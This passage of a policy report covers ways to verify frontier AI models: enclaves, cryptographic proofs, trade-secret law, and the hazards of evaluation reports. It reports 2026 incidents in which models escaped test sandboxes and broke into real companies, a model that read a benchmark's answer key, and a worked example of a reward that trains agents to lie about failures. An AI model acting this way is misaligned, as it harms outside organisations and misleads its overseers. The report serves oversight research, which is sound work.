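OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, piloted the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock files, both organisations reviewed and signed it, and the enclave ran it on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with enclave features. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected). It showed that two organisations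 could complete the procedure, but because the model and data were public, neither would have lost anything if the protection had failed.

The 2026 pilot protected real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, an industry consortium's set of safety tests (MLCommons). Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either.

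Google's half of that promise is less well supported. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the limits that the technical report acknowledges. Google found it too much work to run the model entirely on open-source code, so it kept some of its own code, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The method is meant to protect the evaluator's prompts from the model's owner, but Google owned the model and also supplied the cloud and part of the proof.

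None of this weakens the protection of the weights, which never left Google's cloud in readable form. The pilot is therefore stronger as an answer to the objection about theft than as a guarantee for the evaluator. It was also small, using a model that fitted on one GPU and came from the Flash-Lite line, which Google calls its fastest and cheapest rather than its most capable. The public learned nothing about the model's safety, because AVERI reported its findings to Google in confidence and nobody published a score.

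The US government is interested in the method, as are AI companies. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

#### How much enclaves slow a model down

Trask, Messing and their co-authors put the computing overhead below 5 percent, but this figure comes from Nvidia's measurements of the H100 in 2023, not from the pilot. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, reports a much larger overhead. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters ran 100 times slower in an enclave that had only CPUs than on a GPU, and cost 21.7 times as much to run, mostly because the enclave lacked a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected larger machines to cut the overhead by a factor of two to five.

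The most useful measurements for a large model come from Pour Demain's test on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The test ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in an enclave supplied by Tinfoil, and McCann-Sayles and Verma published the results on Tinfoil's blog. Tinfoil sells such enclaves, so it has an interest in showing that encryption adds little running time. Encryption added 6.7 percent to the running time when the model ran normally and 33.4 percent when the white-box hooks were attached.

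Encryption slows a model more when it has hooks because encryption slows the connection between the CPU and the GPU, and hooks force the two chips to communicate far more often. Both percentages compare encrypted and unencrypted runs of the same kind, so they leave out the slowdown from the hooks themselves. In the example with the factor of 3.5, hooks raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and moving the hooked model into an enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds. That is almost five times as long as the ordinary run, and most of the increase comes from the hooks.

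On these figures, computing cost is a weak reason to refuse an enclave. Trask, Messing and their co-authors found that the main expenses were legal agreements and code review.

#### What an enclave leaves exposed

The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The protection would fail if the manufacturer's secret keys leaked or if it colluded with the cloud company. Researchers have broken earlier secure hardware, for instance by measuring the timing and other side effects of its computations. OpenMined warned in 2024 that large clusters of GPUs may leak information through the timing of messages between them. The most capable models need such clusters to serve many users, but the GLM-5.1 test suggests that a single machine with eight GPUs can be enough for an evaluation.

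Hiding the tests also removes one of the developer's defences against distillation, because the developer cannot monitor prompts it cannot read. Limiting the number of answers would reduce this risk without revealing the prompts. An agreement that the enclave releases only scores would also reduce it, but the evaluator could not then read the answers to catch anything the scoring code missed.

### Proving a result with cryptography

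A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, and in practice nobody can find different weights that match it. The evaluator then sends a prompt, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator checks the proof in seconds and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

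In a basic zero-knowledge audit, the evaluator usually has to know the model's architecture, because the proof follows the calculation step by step. The developer needs the test questions to run the model, so the audit does not keep them secret from the developer. The proof also covers only the calculation. If a person grades the answers, the proof covers the answers but not the grades, and if another model grades them, somebody has to prove that model's calculation as well.

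#### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Producing the proofs is slow. These are times from papers published in 2025 and 2026, some of which quote measurements of older systems:

| Model size | Time to produce a proof | Paper that reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* (2025) |
| 7 billion | 388.3 seconds for one run of the model | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) |
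| 13 billion | 803 seconds for one run, plus 986 seconds for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| 0.125 billion | 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens, including the commitment | *zkLLMPoT* (2026) |
| 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens, including the commitment | *zkLLMPoT* |

The systems differ in hardware, text length and what they prove, so the table does not measure year-to-year progress. *zkLLMPoT* is about proving how a developer trained a model, but most of the computation goes into proving that the model processed a given text correctly, which an audit would also require.

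*DiFR* cites an estimate that the 13-billion-parameter system would need about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, plus another 23 days for commitments. This probably overstates the time an audit would take, because it assumes a new commitment and a separate proof for every token. A developer could instead commit to the weights once and, after the answer is complete, prove a single run of the model over the whole text, since language models can process the tokens of a finished text together.

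The figures in *zkLLMPoT* allow a rough comparison with frontier models, whose sizes developers rarely publish. Take a model with a trillion parameters again, about 77 times as large as the largest one in the paper. If proving time grows in proportion to size, then

130.6 seconds × 77 ≈ 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, for 512 tokens.

In the paper, a model 104 times as large took only 8.3 times as long. If that pattern held, the trillion-parameter model would need about 16 minutes. It may not hold, because the work that depends directly on the number of weights should take up a larger share of the time as models grow.

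A modest test with 1,000 answers of 512 tokens each would then take between 11 and 116 days on the same hardware, if that hardware could handle such a model. The developer could divide the work among many machines. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to prove each layer separately, so all the proofs can run at once and the wait depends on the slowest layer. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work.

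Proofs are harder to produce for longer texts. In the models of roughly a billion parameters that *zkLLMPoT* examines closely, more than half the proving time goes on one step of attention, the part of a model that compares every token with every other. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work in that step. Tests of whether a model can carry out a long hacking task may involve hundreds of thousands of tokens, and proving them all looks impractical for now. An evaluator could instead choose a few short answers at random after the test and ask for proofs of those. This would probably catch a developer that had faked many answers, but it might miss one that had faked only a few.

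#### A faster proof that gives up some secrecy

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that takes much less computation. The developer commits to the whole calculation, and the verifier then asks to see the numbers along a path through the network. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for the zero-knowledge system.

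This speed requires giving up some secrecy, because each proof includes some of the model's activations and weights. A proof is about 3.4 megabytes, roughly half of which is weights and the data needed to check them. At 16 bits per weight, the whole model is 14 gigabytes, so a verifier would need at least 8,000 proofs to collect all of it, and more if the paths overlapped. A few dozen checks would reveal little, but a developer worried about theft would have to count the proofs it hands out, just as it would have to count the measurements that leave a white-box interface.

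### The methods compared

The table shows the largest model in the tests described above and what each method did to the running time.

| Method | Largest model shown | Measured overhead | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less access, more data | 72 billion parameters | No slowdown; 30 times as many transcripts did not quite replace one hidden layer | Theft of weights, and trade secrets in the model's internals |
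| Remote white-box interface | About 744 billion (GLM-5.1, tested inside an enclave) | 3.5 times the ordinary running time with hooks, in the smaller comparison | Theft of weights, if the developer controls what leaves |
| Secure enclave | About 744 billion (GLM-5.1); for a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.7 percent in normal use; 33.4 percent on top of the hooks' own slowdown | Theft of weights, and the evaluator's fear of revealing its tests |
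| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens | Theft of weights, without trust in a chip manufacturer |

A developer that wants to protect its weights can now use an enclave or a remote interface on models of roughly frontier size, with a tolerable increase in computing time. Using both looks better than using either alone, since the enclave can show the evaluator which code took the measurements, and the interface's limits can stop those measurements from revealing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are still far from practical for a full evaluation of a frontier model. Reducing the evaluator's access adds no computing time, but it can leave the evaluator unable to answer the question.

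### Whether the tested model is the one in use

None of these methods, as evaluators have used them so far, shows that the model a developer submitted is the one its customers get. An enclave's signature shows which files ran during the test, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the answers came from the committed weights. A dishonest developer could pass both checks by submitting a safer model than the one it sells.

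Schnabl and colleagues propose closing this gap by running the public service in enclaves too. The auditor would publish the fingerprint of the model it tested, and a customer's software would check that the service's fingerprint matches. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, encryption typically adds 5 to 7 percent to the time of ordinary use, so the extra computing power needed would be noticeable but not prohibitive. Upkeep might be harder, because any change to the software covered by the fingerprint would produce a new fingerprint, and somebody would have to decide each time whether the old test still applied.

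Matching fingerprints would not help with a helpful-only model, because that version deliberately differs from the one on sale. A proof of training might one day show that a developer made one version from the other, but the proofs in *zkLLMPoT* only cover models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Evaluators also cannot test models they don't know about. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model may scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) partway through training but no longer show this behaviour in its final version. According to MINT Research, Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Enclaves could protect the intermediate versions during a test, but evaluators would still depend on the developer to tell them which versions exist.

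## Whether evaluators would reveal trade secrets

Enclaves and limits on outgoing data protect a model's weights, but they do not stop evaluators from remembering what they learn by reading training plans or interviewing engineers. A rival could benefit from that knowledge even if no files leaked.

### What the law protects

The main federal trade secrets statute in the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers almost any business or technical information that meets two conditions. Its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's trade secrets directive, adopted the same year, sets much the same conditions.

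A trade secret can consist of facts that are each public. The EU directive covers information that is secret in its "precise configuration", and US courts have recognised that a novel combination of public information can qualify. A developer that trains mostly on public web pages may therefore have a trade secret in how it selects and mixes them. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions, which a rival could copy, than for general descriptions, which reveal much less.

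Sharing a secret under a confidentiality agreement does not end its legal protection. Companies have to share secrets with employees and suppliers, and the law treats a promise of confidentiality as one of the reasonable measures for protecting them. An evaluator who breaks that promise by publishing the secret or passing it to a rival has misappropriated it, and the developer can sue for damages and ask a court to stop further use. In serious cases, US prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But if the agreement binds the evaluator for only two years, the developer may struggle to argue later that it was still protecting the secret.

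Both laws also allow anyone to discover the same method independently or work it out by examining a product they lawfully have. The EU directive does not restrict employees from using experience and skills they acquired honestly in their jobs, and the US statute does not let a court stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know.

### Why a contract may not reassure a developer

An evaluator could reveal a trade secret without copying a document. Suppose she learns that a developer spent three months on a training method that failed. A year later she works for a rival, whose engineers propose the same method, and she advises against it. She may not remember where she learned that it fails. Her advice saves the rival three months without the first developer ever finding out.

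If an evaluator publishes a secret, a court can award damages but cannot make the information secret again. The evaluator may also be a small nonprofit that could not pay for a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars.

A company that suspects a leak may be unable to prove it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI argued that the complaint did not allege that OpenAI itself had acquired, used or known about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She then refused xAI a six-month pause to look for more evidence because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). In June she dismissed the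 case again, this time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint. She reasoned that asking new employees to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

The dismissals do not establish whether anyone took anything, and a developer might find it easier to prove that a particular evaluator copied a file. But if a developer's methods turned up at a rival after an evaluation, the developer would similarly need specific facts about what had happened inside the rival before a court would let the case go ahead.

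Secrecy also matters more to AI companies than to many other companies. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies turn to trade-secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have relatively few other intellectual property protections.

Evaluators could reveal trade secrets because they may visit several competing developers in one year and see the same kind of information at each. This makes them a greater concern than the length of any one visit would suggest. An evaluator who has spent four weeks on a model still knows far less about it than an engineer who has spent three years on it, and departing engineers already take know-how to competitors, although they change jobs only every few years.

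### Which secrets bear on risk

An evaluator does not need all the information a rival would want. The table lists five kinds of information that an evaluator with access to documents and staff might come across.

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Does it bear on risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe (rewards, stages, failed attempts) | Get similar results with fewer experiments | Yes: rewards can explain why a model deceives or flatters |
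| Data mix (sources, proportions, cleaning) | Buy or collect the sources it lacks | Partly: sources and filtering matter often, exact proportions seldom |
| Architecture | Copy a design that is cheaper to run | Sometimes: for example, if the model does part of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read |
| Planned releases | Time its own launch, or match a feature | Partly: dates and planned safeguards matter, but prices and marketing do not |
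| Methods for using chips efficiently | Train more cheaply | Seldom |

The reasons Hattingh gives for wanting to know about training data include poisoning, in which someone plants data that makes a model behave unsafely in certain circumstances, and contamination, which makes test results less reliable. For instance, a model may score well because it saw the questions in training. An evaluator can sometimes check for these problems without seeing the data. The developer could search its data for the test questions and show the evaluator only the number of matches, although the evaluator would have to reveal the questions or trust a search tool to hide them from the developer.

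An audit can leave out prices, marketing plans and most chip engineering. The training recipe is harder to leave out, because the same fact can be a valuable secret and also explain a dangerous behaviour.

#### A reward that is both

Suppose a developer trains a programming agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks and gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Checking each program thoroughly would cost $2, but the developer has found a way to have a second model grade the agent's final report for 5 cents, with nearly the same gains in ability. A rival that learned the method could grade 40 times as many tasks for the same money.

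The agent earns 1 point when it reports success and the grader accepts the report. It earns 0.2 points for admitting failure and loses 1 point if the grader catches it in a false claim, which happens 20 percent of the time. When the agent has failed at a task, honesty is worth 0.2 points. A false claim of success is worth, on average,

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points.

Lying earns three times as much reward as honesty, so training will tend to produce an agent that lies about its failures. In general, if the grader catches a share *q* of false claims, the expected reward for lying is (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*. Honesty earns more only when this is below 0.2, which requires the grader to catch more than 40 percent of false claims.

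An evaluator who could only query the finished agent might notice that it lied, but would have to guess why. If the developer said it had fixed the problem, the evaluator could not easily tell whether it had changed the incentive to lie or taught the agent to lie less during tests. An evaluator who knew the reward and the grader's error rate could calculate whether the agent could now expect more reward for honesty than for lying.

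The evaluator could publish the finding that the reward favoured undetected false claims over admissions of failure, without explaining how the developer got a cheap grader to work. It would be harder for the evaluator to check the finding without learning the secret itself. To confirm the 20 percent figure, it would probably have to run the grader, and would then know much of what a rival would pay to learn.

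### The developers' case

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that assessors need relevant documents, test results and sometimes access to a model. It wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect sensitive intellectual property, such as training data and model weights. It also says assessors should sign confidentiality agreements, follow strict rules for handling data, and show that they can be trusted with privileged access before getting it.

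The Forum also warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly, because the developer may have used proprietary techniques to draw out a model's abilities, or infrastructure that it cannot share securely. This is a reasonable point, since an evaluator without those techniques or that infrastructure may get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the developer overstated the danger.

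The Forum accepts that assessors reviewing a developer's whole safety argument need its risk analyses, assessment methods, test evidence and criteria for accepting a risk. Giving assessors no more than they need is a sensible rule, but someone has to decide what they need. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the work should go. In the invented case above, the developer could say that the agent's outputs were enough, and the evaluator could hardly show that the reward mattered without having seen it. The rule would be more convincing if someone other than the developer could settle such disputes.

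### Auditors, patent examiners and drug regulators

Advocates of auditing reply that outsiders routinely see valuable secrets. Financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security specialists all do, and Brundage and colleagues point to product testing laboratories. Patent examiners read about inventions before publication, and drug regulators see how companies make their medicines.

Several of these people work under legal duties that AI evaluators lack. Professional rules require US accountants to keep clients' information confidential, and accountants who break them can lose their licences. Federal law requires the patent office to keep applications confidential until it publishes them, usually 18 months after filing. It also bars the office's staff from acquiring patents, except by inheritance, while they work there and for a year afterwards. Federal employees, including those at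 the patent office and the Food and Drug Administration, can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Private AI evaluators don't need a licence, and no professional body can ban them from the work.

These duties probably help, but they do not fully explain why companies share their secrets. Companies also give access to security specialists and prospective buyers, who work mainly under contracts, as AI evaluators do. A company shows a buyer its books because it wants the sale, and a drug maker describes its manufacturing process because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. AI developers have had much weaker reasons to share, since most outside evaluation has been voluntary. The comparison suggests that companies will accept the risk to their secrets when they gain enough from sharing them.

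The kinds of information also differ. Financial auditors mostly need accounts and contracts, and can often work without learning how a product is made. Patent applicants generally expect to publish their inventions in return for exclusive rights. Drug regulators are the closest match, because they see technical details the manufacturer hopes to keep secret for good, but they are public employees who don't work for the manufacturer's competitors.

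Penalties do not prevent every leak either. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff had used confidential information about which of its audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Some of that information came through people KPMG had hired from the board.

Brundage and colleagues propose some of the missing institutions: an accreditation programme for auditors, and a nonprofit body that oversees them and can revoke their accreditation. Losing accreditation would hurt an evaluator more than a lawsuit in which the developer might never be able to prove the leak, but revocation would not help with leaks that nobody detects.

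### How courts have treated the argument

The main court test of the trade-secret objection so far concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, companies that offer generative AI to Californians must publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the sources, the size of the datasets and any cleaning. The law also covers systems released since 2022.

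xAI sued in December 2025 to block it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. According to xAI, rivals that learned of a source they lacked would immediately try to acquire it, and the size of its datasets would help them find gaps in their own. The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids, and that it compels speech and is too vague.

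California's supporters consider the requirement much more modest. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that companies need not publish datasets, algorithms or source code. Who is right depends largely on how much detail the state demands, because a rival might learn a good deal from the name of an obscure supplier of medical transcripts but little from "public web pages and licensed news archives".

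In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He did not rule out that it could prove this later.

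OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without suing, and Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* argues that xAI must now explain why its situation is different. But the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, describes both summaries as general, especially OpenAI's. They are evidence that a company can publish a vague summary without harm, but provide little evidence about the effects of publishing a detailed one.

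xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November. One of them also pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had published no decision by 28 November 2026. The lower court had paused its proceedings, and companies still had to publish the summaries. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so the underlying claims remain undecided.

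AB 2013 concerns public disclosure, so much of xAI's argument does not apply to a confidential audit. The company says that consumers cannot use technical details about datasets and that only competitors would benefit. An auditor could use those details, and competitors would not see them. xAI also cites protective orders that courts have used to safeguard AI training data in other lawsuits. Such orders typically let the other side's lawyers and experts examine sensitive material under restrictions, which is similar to what advocates of auditing propose.

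The property argument would also be weaker against a law that required confidential audits. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that whether the government has taken them depends heavily on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality. Such a law would preserve the secrecy of developers' information, and developers would know the rules before they built their next model. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need for information.

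California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) warns that developers may invoke trade secrecy to avoid accountability. Readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a valuable method or an embarrassing test result, but an auditor who had seen the original could. The trade-secret objection to publication is therefore also a reason to allow confidential audits.

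### Remedies and their side effects

In 2026, developers and evaluators negotiated over the right to redact reports. Redaction can keep trade secrets out of a report, but the evaluator may still remember them. The easiest way to limit this risk is to show the evaluator less, and some audits need little access. For audits that need more, the usual proposals restrict where evaluators can work, which clients they can take, and how they do the job.

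Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These are meant to keep auditors independent, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the audited company may go easy on it. Protecting trade secrets would require a delay before auditors join the company's competitors. A US rule for financial auditors bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company that has hired a member of the audit team as chief executive or a senior finance officer within the past year. This rule protects independence but does not stop that person from joining a competitor.

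A cooling-off rule that also barred evaluators from working for a developer's competitors would close most of the industry to them for a year or more. Evaluators need skills that AI companies also want, and many would hesitate to take a job that cut off their next one. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that people with the right mix of skills are scarce. Making developers' former staff wait before becoming evaluators would keep out people who often know best where to look for problems. California, home to several leading developers, voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so a cooling-off clause in an evaluator's contract might be unenforceable there without a new law.

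Developers could also insist that an evaluator serve only one of them at a time. This would stop a firm from carrying fresh knowledge between rivals, but it would leave far fewer evaluators available. If five developers each want two evaluators and only six firms are qualified, at most six of the ten jobs can be filled. A firm with one client also loses its entire income when that client leaves, so it has a strong reason to avoid unwelcome findings. It also cannot compare developers, so it may not notice that a practice its client calls normal is unusually careless. Financial auditing has not needed such a ban. Ernst & Young, for example, has audited both Alphabet and Amazon for years.

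Supervised work limits what an evaluator can do with sensitive material. The evaluator reads documents at the developer's office, on a machine that cannot copy or send them, and someone checks the evaluator's notes before they leave the office. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement. The rest of the team must then rely on those members' judgement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But if the developer supplies that system, the evaluator must trust the developer's own product to report its weaknesses.

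By supervising evaluators, the developer also learns what they are looking for. Staff could tidy up a file before an evaluator asks for it, and few engineers will admit to a shortcut with a manager in the room. Evaluators would keep more independence if the developer supervised their access to documents but not their interviews, and if a neutral party kept the record of what they read and opened it only after a specific allegation.

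Because so few evaluators are available, restricting individuals seems better than restricting whole firms. The two or three people who have studied one developer's training recipe could wait a year before working for its closest competitors, while their colleagues continued to serve all of these companies. A very small firm might not have enough specialists to do this, but it would lose much less work than if it were banned from serving two developers.

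## Whether verification spreads hazardous information or causes accidents

Verification could spread hazardous information, which threatens the public more than the developer. An evaluator might publish a report that shows attackers what a model can do or where its safeguards fail, or someone might leak test materials about weapons or hacking. A rule that keeps evaluators from working for a developer's rivals would not stop a criminal from using this information. A test can also harm outsiders directly. In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of several real companies during security tests.

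### What a report can give away

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives real help with one stage of making a biological weapon, and that a certain style of request gets past the filter meant to block such help. If the evaluator publishes that style of request, anyone with an account can use it until the developer repairs the filter. After the repair, the published description is much less dangerous, although the same style of request may still work on another company's model. The finding about the model's ability stays dangerous for longer, because an attacker can learn from it which model to seek out and what to use it for. Evaluators can therefore usually disclose how a safeguard was broken soon after the repair, but they may have to keep a finding about ability secret for years.

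The Frontier Model Forum, arguing on the developers' side, similarly wants documents for reviewers to balance completeness with security, particularly when a detailed description of safeguards could help someone exploit them. But developers need the details to fix those safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that developers could improve their safeguards after feedback on specific attacks.

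Evaluators usually handle this by giving the developer a full report and the public a summary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR prepared private reports before it published its findings. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents that summer, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they could in some earlier work.

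Governments withhold even more when a test concerns nuclear weapons. In its May 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests its models for nuclear and radiological risks and that Anthropic does not publish the results. The agency gives even Anthropic only general scores and guidance. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic also said it had withheld most of the transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

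A reader of the public version can no longer check the conclusion. Suppose a summary states only that a model scored below the danger threshold on a biology test. If the threshold was 50 percent and the model answered 20 of 50 questions correctly, it scored 40 percent, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be above the threshold. If it answered 200 of 500 correctly, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the conclusion looks much more reliable. The evaluator can publish the number of questions, the score and the threshold without revealing the questions, and those numbers would not help anyone make a weapon.

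Public reports often leave out this harmless information too. Evaluators said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no standard governs what a report includes or omits, and that system cards can give little detail about how testers reached their results. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than agreed, and that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. These details help readers judge how far to trust the result without revealing any biology to an attacker.

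### When test materials leak

The materials for a weapons test may be more dangerous than the report on its results. Besides questions, a test needs correct answers and scoring instructions, which experts may have written to cover the steps where amateurs usually fail. A hacking test may include working attacks. Transcripts of successful runs can be even more dangerous, because they may put scattered information in a usable order. An evaluator can replace the most dangerous questions with harmless ones that require similar skills, but the results are then weaker evidence about the real danger.

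Leaks also make a test unreliable, since a model that has seen the answers will score well whatever its ability. Evaluators now have to stop models from finding the answers themselves. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, found that the Chinese model Kimi had copied a benchmark's files from the software site GitHub and read the answer key instead of solving the task. The firm had blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable so that the test machine could maintain its software, according to ComplexDiscovery. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

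This hazard gives developers a fair reason to demand secure storage and prompt deletion, especially since Hurel and her co-authors rate evaluation data as a high risk for accidental exposure. It is a weaker reason to refuse outside tests, because the evaluator often wrote the dangerous questions and would have them anyway, and secure enclaves can keep the questions from the developer. The test transcripts are a new hazard, but they exist even when the developer's own staff run the test.

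### The breaches during cyber tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records of test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed the break-ins at three organisations mentioned above.

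All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it stopped. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

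Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Meta and Google had similar cases. Irregular had built the test environments for all of them:

| Developer | Who ran the test | What the models entered | The developer's account of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular, in environments that Irregular built | Three organisations in the July disclosure, and others in the January incident | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access; later, also the models' own behaviour |
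| Meta | Irregular, for Meta | One company | Irregular's misconfiguration |
| Google | Irregular, for Google | Three companies | An error in the test environment, but no misalignment, because the model stopped |

Meta blamed its partner most plainly. A spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular answered that the breach was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no sophisticated attack (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). NPR's reporter Huo Jingnan called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" (2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*).

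Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular told the company about them in late July. Gemini guessed a password to enter a company that had the same name as the fictional target, then in other runs found publicly exposed login details and used them to enter two more. Google told the three companies and federal authorities but confirmed the breaches publicly only after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, as Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports. Google told the *Journal* that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had not harmed the companies, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports. Google also did not consider them misalignment, because the model had stopped when it recognised that the systems were real.

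In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepts that it left internet access on unintentionally and that its staff did not notice that the fictional company name matched a real web address. It also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario that several customers used. This does not fit easily with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents disclosed in July came from three different scenarios. All three involved the open internet connection. A better check on company names might have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7 but not the other two incidents, which did not depend on a shared name.

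#### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. Its models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they saw was a simulation, and Anthropic took this largely at face value.

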